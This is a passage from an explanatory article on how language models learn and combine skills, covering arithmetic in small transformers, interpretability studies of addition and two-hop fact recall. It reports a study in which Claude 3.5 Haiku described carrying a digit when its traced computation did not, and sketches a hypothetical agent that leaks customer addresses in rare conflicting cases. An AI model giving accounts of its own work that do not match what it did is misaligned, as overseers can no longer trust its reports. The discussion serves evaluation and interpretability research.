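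The model had more trouble with the researchers' other tasks. In one, it compares two four-digit numbers and answers "<", ">" or "=". In a fifth of the training pairs, the two numbers are equal, so the model has to learn when to answer "=". The researchers tested it on pairs that differ in exactly one digit. For about the first 200 steps, it did well on pairs like 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the thousands digit. Its error rate on such pairs then rose, and fell again only after about step 500. This is probably because the model was learning to answer "=" when digits match, and three of the four digits match in these pairs. The same temporary rise in errors appeared with other random seeds.

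Skills that a model has already mastered can interfere too. *When Skills Fail to Compose* found that extra training that improved a combination of skills could damage one of those skills.

Zhao and colleagues' third task is to sort four numbers of three or four digits. The model should compare lengths first, since a four-digit number is always larger than a three-digit one, and compare digits only where lengths are equal. Early in training, it often compared digits first. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it began its answer with 2, presumably because 2 is the smallest first digit. It made this mistake on 78% of such lists at step 150, and less often as training continued.

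A stranger kind of error lasted until the end. Take the list

1000, 6589, 6682, 9999

This is already in order, so the model only has to copy it. But it sometimes wrote

1000, 6582, 6689, 9999

The middle two numbers are not in the input. The model has joined the first three digits of each number to the last digit of the other, which Zhao and colleagues call a mixing error. Sorting by the second digits, 5 and 6, would put 6589 first, while sorting by the last digits, 9 and 2, would put it second. If the model sorts each column of digits partly independently of the others, it will put 5 before 6 and 2 before 9, which gives this wrong answer.

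To test this, the researchers compared lists in which the two cues conflict with lists in which they agree. They also changed other digits in the middle two numbers while keeping the conflict:

| Middle two numbers | What is different | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6589, 6682 | second and last digits conflict | 6.63% |
| 6582, 6689 | second and last digits agree | 3.61% |
| 6589, 7682 | conflict, but the first digits differ | 3.61% |
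| 6589, 6672 | conflict, but the third digits differ | 0% |

The model's total error rate on the ordinary test was only 1.7%. The model made mixing errors nearly twice as often when cues conflicted as when they agreed, which supports the idea that the skills compete.

The last row of the table suggests a second cause, because mixing errors disappear when the third digits differ, even though the cues still conflict. When both middle inputs have an 8 in third place, the model may continue from the wrong 8 after writing 658. Competition between skills and copying from the wrong place probably both contribute to the errors.

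Zhao and colleagues argue that the unusual order of learning makes a model less robust. Their experiments show the order and the errors, but do not compare these models with ones that learned the same task in the human order. So it is uncertain how much enforcing the human order in training would reduce the brittleness.

### Larger models and written steps

A 10-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, so the researchers repeated the addition experiment with 20 million and 100 million parameters. The larger models needed more training steps but still learned the digits from the thousands down.

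They also fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, already trained on a large and varied collection of text. Before fine-tuning, it got none of the sums right. Over 200,000 steps of fine-tuning, it improved at the highest place first, though it never reached full accuracy. They ran this test only in the plain format, where the model has to write the thousands digit first anyway, so the result is less surprising than the one for small models with reversed answers.

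Another possible remedy is a scratchpad, which is a chain of thought in a fixed format. The researchers tried two formats. One splits the sum by place before giving the answer. For the sum of 349, 102, 382 and 907, the model would write:

100(3 + 1 + 3 + 9) + 10(4 + 0 + 8 + 0) + 1(9 + 2 + 2 + 7) = 1740

The longer scratchpad adds a line with the total for each place, 100(16) + 10(12) + 1(20), before the answer. The model needed about 60,000 steps to learn the task without a scratchpad, 10,000 with the shorter one and 1,000 with the longer one. With the shorter scratchpad, it still learned the places in order from the thousands down to the ones. With the longer one, it learned the thousands first and then the other three places almost together.

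Zhao and colleagues conclude that scratchpads can fail to enforce the rules of addition. But they did not test a scratchpad that follows the school method, since both of their formats list the hundreds before the units and neither includes carries. The longer format also cut the training time by a factor of about 60, which may matter more in practice than the order. Satariyan and colleagues found something similar for multiplication, where their model reached 100% accuracy within 13,000 steps when it could write out its working.

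### Longer word problems

To see whether larger models have similar weaknesses, Zhao and colleagues chose 50 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics word problems. Each question involves adding several numbers, and they extended each with one to six extra clauses. In one question, Billy sells DVDs, and his first three customers buy one each. The extra clauses describe more customers and how many DVDs they buy, so the model has more numbers to add at the end.

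The researchers tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including some specialised in mathematics. All ten became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. Some errors looked like the mixing errors in sorting. For example, one model correctly listed nine numbers to add, including 48 twice, but then added 48 three times and got 640 instead of 592. Other models left out a term they had already worked out. Models also made plain arithmetic mistakes and confused weekly amounts with daily ones.

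The researchers describe the change as a mild distribution shift, but some of the longer problems are much harder than the originals. One original problem asks how many sheep three owners have together if the first has 20, the second has 4 times as many as the first, and the third has twice as many as the second. The answer is 260. The version with six extra clauses has nine owners, each with several times as many sheep as the one before, and the answer is 327,720. Longer problems also give the model more chances to make ordinary mistakes. If errors are independent, a model that gets each term right 98% of the time will get only 83% of nine-term sums right. So a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the model combines its skills badly, and the repeated and missing terms are better evidence of that.

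In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose a competing explanation for the arithmetic slips. They suggest that language models writing a sum from left to right look only one column ahead for carries. This usually works for two numbers, but it fails for 147 + 255, where the middle digits add to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the units. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, and looking one column ahead is often not enough. Baeumel and colleagues found that the errors of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B closely matched this account. If they are right, errors in long sums could come from how a model looks for carries, regardless of the order in which it learned the digits.

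*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) also finds that models fail on altered GSM8K problems for several different reasons. At least one model seems to reason well but struggles with larger numbers. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B are two of the ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested, and the only explanation the paper finds for one drop in their accuracy is that they reproduce patterns from their training data. This explanation fits the view of Zhao and colleagues better than the others do, but it concerns only those two models.

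All ten models date from 2024, and newer models often handle altered problems better. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM8K problems with changed names or numbers. Its accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points when it reasoned in writing. These changes are milder than adding six clauses, so the two results are not directly comparable. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the presentation of competition problems in 13 ways. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Evidently, a strong model can score well on ordinary tests and still do much worse when problems are presented differently.

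Large models may also work quite differently from the small ones. Zhao and colleagues' transformers write one digit at a time, whereas Llama 3 usually writes up to three digits as a single token, so it has to produce a three-digit answer in one step. Other researchers have traced circuits for addition inside large models, but Zhao and colleagues looked only at inputs and outputs. They found that the larger models make errors similar to those of the small ones, and they acknowledge that this does not establish a shared mechanism.

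The link to alignment is even more speculative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their findings are relevant to it and mention emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. None of their experiments tests a safety rule or harmful behaviour. The arithmetic results make it plausible that a model could learn a safety rule in a form its developers did not expect, but they do not show how often this happens.

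### What an average score can hide

The results are more directly useful to anyone who tests models for safety, because several of the faults did not show up in ordinary tests. In the comparison task, accuracy on test pairs drawn the same way as the training data improved steadily for every kind of pair. Only specially built pairs revealed that the model had temporarily become worse at pairs that differ only in the thousands.

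Sorting gives an even clearer example. In one version, Zhao and colleagues drew all the numbers uniformly from 0 to 9999. The model soon sorted lists drawn this way perfectly, but it got fewer than 10% right when the four numbers all had different lengths, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920. Only about one in 57,000 random lists has this property, so a test with 10,000 random lists would probably contain none.

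Similar gaps could easily arise in a safety test. Suppose an office agent has learned to follow its manager's instructions and to keep customers' addresses private. In 98% of its jobs, the same action satisfies both. In the other 2% they conflict, and the agent reveals an address in 40% of those. Its overall violation rate is 0.8%, which may look acceptable. An evaluator who reports the conflicting cases separately would see the 40% rate. The sorting experiment suggests looking for such cases deliberately, by finding two things the model has learned and building test items where they lead to different actions.

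Averages can also hide changes between two versions of a model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends comparing the scores item by item and averaging the worst changes, for example the worst tenth. Suppose an update fixes five of 100 test cases and breaks five others. The average change is zero. But in the worst tenth, five cases went from success to failure and five stayed the same, so the average change there is −0.5.

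This measure would still miss a dangerous failure that existed before the update, because that case's score does not change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* therefore groups the cases with the highest expected harm separately from those that changed most. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that evaluators should report worst-case bounds or other measures of uncertainty, and how much the score varies when they reword the questions. But rewording would probably not have exposed the sorting model's trouble with lengths, because it depended on which numbers appeared together.

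## How a large model adds, and how it says it adds

Zhao and colleagues had to infer their models' method of addition from the answers alone. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, as it added 36 and 59. The model answered correctly, but the method it described afterwards was not the one it had used.

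### How researchers trace a calculation

The neurons of a transformer are the small units in the component that transforms each token's list of numbers separately. They are hard to interpret, because one neuron typically takes part in many unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues get around this by drawing an attribution graph, which is a map of the steps from a prompt to the model's next token:

1. They train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the neurons using 30 million features. A feature is like a neuron that is rarely active, and it often stands for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.
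2. They run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
3. They drop the weak contributions and group features with similar meanings, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The fourth step is necessary because the replacement model is an imperfect copy. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it does not explain why information moved from one token to another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they present are successes.

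### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The second finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer, so the first path can be off by almost 5. If the paths combine this simply, a worse estimate would give 85 or 105, an error of exactly 10.

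The school method also uses the fact that 6 and 9 make 15, but the graph shows no carrying. The size estimate already includes the extra ten because it is based on both numbers in full.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. When they traced this longer conversation, they found the same features behind the 95 as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned to add and to explain addition. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas its way of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

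The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that pairs 9 with 9, the model predicted 1998. The model had evidently learned an operation it could use in many places, though this was not the procedure it described.

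### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied four open models, including Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly used activation patching, in which they ran the model on one prompt but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model then shifted towards the second prompt's answer, that component mattered for the calculation.

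Researchers call the components that mattered a circuit. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to calculate the answers.

Most of these neurons seem to follow simple rules, or heuristics. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more probable. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers are equal. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each make 158 slightly more probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the model combines the effects of the rules without applying them in a fixed order.

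The researchers classified 91% of the important neurons as implementing heuristics. This figure depends on their categories and on a fairly lenient test, which a neuron passed if about 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly fitted the rule. The experiments that switched neurons off are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

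Llama had more matching neurons on the problems it got wrong than on the ones it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. Its wrong answers therefore did not come from a lack of relevant rules.

Claude's two paths fit this description fairly well, since one is a rule about the sum's range and the other about its remainder after division by ten. But all four models process numbers of up to several digits as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which process one digit at a time might work differently, because the school method depends on separating the digits.

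### Longer sums and newer models

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, to add three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model writes each answer digit by digit from the left. They then trained probes, small programs that estimate a particular quantity from the network's activity.

The probes could read the sum of the current column, as the school method requires. But the carry seems to exist as a continuous estimate. For a given column, let r₁ be the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential as

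Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens and ones digits add up to 14 and 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model works with Φ plus some random noise. A small error doesn't change the digit at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. The model's mistakes did cluster near such thresholds. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some models look only one column ahead for carries, which would be a cruder version of the same estimate, 1.4 instead of 1.51.

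So Qwen's method is closer to the school method than Claude's is, because it uses column sums and a carry. But it estimates the carry from everything to the right instead of working up from the units. Like Claude's method, it combines an exact part with an approximate one.

A model's accuracy also depends on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. On 2,520 multiplications, the 8B model got 96.9% right when they were written as code, 75.4% as equations and 65.3% as word problems.

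Naganna and colleagues found a core of neurons that the model uses for all three formats. They took problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit. But the copied activity comes from a run that had solved the same problem, so it may already contain the answer. The repair therefore shows that the last stage works in every format, but is weaker evidence about what went wrong earlier.

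Heuristics therefore appear in more than one family of models, but the details vary. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic is still an open problem. The models Wen and Naganna studied have at most 8 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may add differently.

### Through the middle step or around it

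The same question arises for any chain g(f(x)). To find out whether a model computes f(x) on the way to the answer, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for it inside Llama 3 3B using the logit lens. This technique applies the network's final step to earlier layers to show which words the network would rate most likely if it stopped there.

In one task, the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, such as "auténtico" for "bogus", whose opposite is "authentic". The English opposite almost always appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. In another task, the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, such as 1942 for *Cape Fear*, which Martin Scorsese directed. The model usually produced the right year without any detectable trace of the director. Even adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling.

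Accuracy explained only 22% of the variation across tasks in how strongly the middle step showed up, while the way the model stores words explained 65%. The model tended to skip the middle step when adding the same list of numbers to the list for any x brought it close to the list for the answer. Such a task may have become a single skill for the model, although a person would see two.

The logit lens can miss information that the network stores in another form, so failing to find f(x) does not prove that the model never computed it. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect computing f(x) as an intermediate step to generalise better to new combinations, but they did not test this.

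### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Vegner and colleagues distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations. A model has systematic representations if its internal states are built from parts that each contribute much the same thing wherever they occur. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representations, but most benchmarks test only behaviour.

Neither kind of systematicity guarantees the other. Vegner and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to match pairs of objects by whether the two were the same or different. Some animals passed by reacting to how much variety they saw, without comparing the objects. Conversely, a child may understand something and still fail the test because of distraction. Qwen's errors look like the child's, since Wen and colleagues could often read the correct column sum and carry from the network when its answer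 was wrong, and they used these readings to correct some answers.

An unfamiliar procedure can also have systematic parts. Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 makes the same contribution in a sum and in a citation, which is some evidence that the representation is systematic. If developers find that a model does not use the school method, that does not show it has merely memorised answers.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, try to put a number on systematic representation. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves how things combine. Let Φ(e) now stand for the list of numbers that a network produces for an expression e. If the network represents commands systematically, one fixed operation, written ⋆, should turn the lists for "jump" and "twice" into the list for "jump twice". The homomorphism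 error is the average distance by which this fails:

HE = E[ d( Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂) ) ]

Here ∘ joins two expressions, d is a distance, and E is the average over many pairs. The researchers fit ⋆ to examples from the training data.

Small transformers were trained on commands like those of SCAN, with up to 15 meaningless words mixed in. As more of these words were added, the error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on new, longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to these results explains 73% of the variation in accuracy. Training the networks to keep the error low also raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023).

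The idea is sound, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy varied by only five points. An and Du also define the list for "jump twice" as the average of the lists for its two words, so the operation ⋆ can succeed just by learning to take an average, however the network combines the words. The error could therefore be low even in a network that does not represent commands systematically.

### What an explanation can establish

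Claude's answer was correct and its explanation was plausible, but it had used a different procedure. This case shows that a correct answer and a plausible explanation don't establish how a model reached its answer, but it doesn't show how often explanation and procedure differ. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where the two matched. Claude wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did calculate the root of 64. Reasoning written before the answer differs from an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use the written steps as input.

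An explanation given afterwards comes from a separate computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation starts from the answer already given and may never use the information that produced that answer. Even an accurate explanation does little to show that the model observed its own computation. If Claude had carried the 1, it would presumably have given the same reply, and that reply could still have come from textbooks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because it learned this from its training data.

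Training may narrow the gap. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, a model's faithful reports about its own decisions lagged far behind its performance, then appeared suddenly. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that fine-tuning might only teach a model facts about itself, which it repeats without monitoring what it is doing.

People also misreport how they calculate. Most adults would say that they remember what 3 + 2 is, but Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, argue that they may be counting very quickly without noticing. Other psychologists disagree, and the debate relies on response times because asking people would not settle it. Second graders have solved problems like 18 + 5 − 5 too fast to have done the sums, yet reported adding and subtracting every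 number. Most noticed the shortcut within a few more problems. Children's reports can also be fairly accurate. In *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, the accounts of 106 Dutch pupils largely fitted known patterns of speed and errors.

So a wrong explanation is not by itself a sign of dishonesty or poor arithmetic. Parallel heuristics may be more robust than a single procedure, because when one fails, the others often still produce the right answer. The procedure hardly matters for two-digit addition, since anyone can check all 10,000 sums, but it matters more for a safety rule, because nobody can check every case the rule covers.

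Suppose an office agent leaves a column of customers' addresses out of a report and explains that addresses are private. It may have applied the privacy rule to the column's contents, or it may only have reacted to the heading "Address". The omission and the explanation fit both procedures, but the second would reveal the addresses if the heading were "Deliver to". To find out which procedure the agent used, an evaluator can change the heading and leave the contents alone, which is more informative than asking the agent for its reasons.

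## Questions that need two remembered facts

Anyone who has learned that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, can easily answer the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The question is a chain g(f(x)), like adding 100 and then doubling, except that f and g are now facts the model has to remember. Researchers call the item that links the two facts, here Hay, the bridge.

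Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether language models can answer such questions without first writing down the bridge. They invented all the people and cities, so no model could have learned the answers in its earlier training.

### Perfect recall, chance accuracy

The researchers made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 of these (the demonstrated set), the training data contained the two single facts and the two-step question, answered once with a written intermediate step and once directly. For the other 243, it contained only the two single facts. Every question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which gave 68,580 training examples. The test consisted of the two-step questions about the 243 triplets.

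The demonstrated triplets show the model how the researchers want it to combine facts. A model that learns this should also handle the other 243 triplets, since it has learned all the individual facts.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the new two-step questions when they could write a chain of thought, such as stating that Russ's spouse is Hay before naming the city. But when they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance, so the compositionality gap was about as large as it can be.

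Low accuracy can hide partial knowledge, because a model may assign the correct city a fairly high probability and still assign another city a higher one. To check for this in the two open models, the researchers compared the probability of the correct city with the probability of cities from other test questions. The two were nearly the same throughout training, so the models had not learned even a weak link between Russ and Showing.

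### Looking up facts in the right layers

One possible reason is that a transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order, and earlier research suggests that it stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. To answer the question about Russ directly, it has to find Hay in one layer and then use Hay to find Showing in a later one. Suppose it stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10. By the time it finds Hay, it has passed layer 10 and can't go back. A chain of thought solves this problem, because once "Hay" is in the text, the network starts again from the first layer with Hay as part of its input.

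If layer order were the only obstacle, models should still get about half of the questions right, because two facts stored in random layers would be in the right order half of the time, and more often if the network stores some facts in several places. Models score at chance, which is far too low for layer order to be the whole explanation.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, store the facts in the right order. They trained it on the first facts, such as Russ's marriage, changing only layers 0 to 12, then on the second facts, such as Hay's birthplace, changing only layers 12 to 24, and finally on two-step questions with all layers free to change. They went through these stages twice to keep the model from forgetting the earlier ones. The correct answers became slightly more probable but stayed close to chance. The training also made the model worse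 at recalling single facts and at written reasoning, so I find this experiment less convincing than the argument about the missing 50%.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to train the first step directly. An extra training signal pushed the network to represent "Hay" in one of its middle layers whenever it processed a description such as "Russ's spouse". The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether it would have used the intermediate answer if it had found it.

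Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the bridge's two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. To answer directly, the network must use the output of the first step as the input of the second, and it may represent the two quite differently.

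### When direct answers work

Models did better when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. In one version of the experiment, each document that stated Russ's marriage then stated Hay's birthplace, and Llama 3 8B could answer some new two-step questions directly. Inserting a few details about the couple between the two facts made little difference, but inserting facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and inserting facts about ten lowered it to chance.

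However, this success is ambiguous. Training on a document that mentions Russ and later Showing makes "Showing" more probable after "Russ", so the model may have learned a direct link between the two without going through Hay.

Llama could also answer some questions when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other triplets. It didn't have to recall anything, because attention can retrieve both facts from the text.

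The most informative test combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers trained Llama on invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created that language. Llama had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala during its initial training on large amounts of text. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but when answering directly it got only about 20% of the two-step questions right. If combining the facts had added no difficulty, it should have got about 64% right. Still, 20% is well above chance, and Llama couldn't have learned the answer from a document linking Nadia to Odersky, because Nadia is invented.

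This result changed the paper's conclusion. Balesni and colleagues had called their first version *The Two-Hop Curse*, and its summary stressed that models "completely fail" to combine facts learned separately. The revised version says that language models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-step reasoning, and limits the complete failure to cases where both facts are new. Later papers still use the term "two-hop curse".

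### Why the second fact matters more

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one fact from pretraining makes such a difference. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. Some facts also appeared in two-step training questions, while others appeared only on their own. The networks first memorised the training data, then learned to answer new two-step questions if both facts had appeared in other such questions. After much more training, they could also answer questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own, but never those whose second fact had appeared only on its own.

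The researchers used certain facts only as the first step in training questions. The networks then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step. In Hadley's terms, the networks showed weak systematicity but not strong systematicity.

This pattern fits the results of Balesni and colleagues. The birthplaces in their 243 test triplets had appeared only in isolation, and the models could not use them as the second step in answering a question. The creator of Scala is different, because pretraining probably included many texts that refer to Scala indirectly and then mention something about it.

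Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the role of pretraining more directly. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend, one enemy, and details such as a birthday and an employer. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on all the biographies, but added combined information, such as the birthday of somebody's friend, for only some of the people. For everyone else, the basic model recalled 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of the two-step questions. They tried nine formats for the combined information, and the best raised accuracy to 83% for the people it covered, on questions left out of fine-tuning. For everyone else, accuracy never rose above 2%.

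Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if its pretraining data included those people in combined contexts. But the successful formats included statements that gave the combined fact without naming the friend, so some of the 83% may come from memorization. The researchers suspect the models learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts. Their largest model had only 774 million parameters, and they tested the nine formats only on GPT-2 models.

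### Knowing a fact in a usable form

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside an eight-layer transformer trained on the same kind of data Ye and colleagues used. For a single fact, the network had usually found the answer by layer 5, and the layers above only converted it into an output. So when the network learned where Hay was born, its upper layers did not need to learn how to get from Hay to Showing. In a two-step question, the lower layers find Hay, and the upper layers then have to get from Hay to Showing, which they never learned to do.

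To test this, the researchers tried to predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5 with a linear mapping, which only multiplies and adds. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-step questions, so the upper layers evidently do more computation on those questions.

The layer-order account is therefore right that the second fact has to be available in later layers, but training on single facts may not put it there in a usable form. Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the network runs the same four layers twice. On the second pass, it can look up Hay's birthplace with the same weights that learned it. This looped transformer reliably answered all types of two-step question, including those whose second fact had appeared in training only by itself. The exposure that Karmim and colleagues call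 necessary may therefore be necessary only for ordinary transformers.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found a problem with the first fact instead. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. The model can repeat this, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it often names the head of state of her old country or answers "Japan". Shi found that the middle layers, where the second step begins to read the bridge, still represented her country much as they had before fine-tuning. The change was mostly near the output, where it helps the model say "Japan" but comes too late for the second step.

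Shi's remedy is an extra term in the training objective:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the list of numbers that the network produces at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The list e is what the original network produces at the same layer when it reads "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Training makes L small, so the network comes to represent the phrase much as it represents "Japan". A second term keeps training from also changing other people's countries.

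Shi tested the method on Llama 3 8B, using the invented people and real items from Balesni and colleagues. The model answered 17% of the two-step questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% after the new method. The most one could expect is about 67%, which is how often the model got the second step right when the question named the real item. Adding the training signals that Balesni and colleagues had used for the first step gave at most 22%. The targets of those signals were the word the model would say or its raw form in the input, and the second step evidently uses neither.

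Shi concludes that the model's reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning merely stores the new fact in the wrong form. Zhang and colleagues found that the first step worked and the second did not. These findings need not conflict, because the experiments tested different situations. In Shi's experiments, the first fact is new and the model has known the second since pretraining. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the failures occur when the second fact has appeared only by itself. Both facts are new in the question about Russ, so both problems could apply. Shi's method has not been tested on that case.

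Changing the training data can also help. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added examples in which the correct response to each bridge is the bridge itself, such as "Hay" for "Hay". With invented data, this was enough to make two-step combination reliable. They explain that without these examples, a network can learn the two facts using unrelated internal features, one set for giving Hay as an answer and another for receiving Hay as a question.

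These findings make it harder to tell from the outside whether a model can combine two facts. The logit lens, which reads words from a network's middle layers, isn't conclusive either, because a network can contain the bridge in readable form without being able to use it. Ye and colleagues could read the correct bridge from their network in 92% of cases while it was still only memorising, long before it could answer new questions.

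### Real facts and newer models

Testing a model on invented facts rules out memorised answers, but the model may handle these facts differently from those it learned in pretraining. With real facts, the model may have memorised the answer. For example, a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" can answer Yoko Ono without recalling John Lennon, because many texts mention her and the song together.

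One solution is to leave out every question whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in the training data. On the remaining questions, the best models of 2024 combined two facts they knew about 80% of the time when the bridge between the facts was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Ordinary text probably links facts through countries much more often than through years, so exposure during training might explain the difference. An average over both kinds of question would be a poor measure of performance on either.

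Another solution is to ask for combinations that hardly anyone would have written down, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The results for direct answers to questions of this type were:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

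Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%, so GPT-4 had practically no ability to take three steps. With four steps, all the models in this comparison scored at or near chance.

The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question but give the network more tokens on which to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini's score on two-step questions was 46% instead of 60%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its chain of thought, so suppressing it required a workaround. There is a small chance that the model still sometimes reasoned in writing, which would make its scores too high.

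*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to expect the sharp drop with each further step. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models to answer questions with two, three and four steps directly. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers grew linearly.

Newer models have since gone beyond three steps. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 questions and put each at least 20 times to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the questions form a series. The first asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to Belgrade's international airport. This takes about three steps. The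 others add one step at a time by describing Belgrade less and less directly:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

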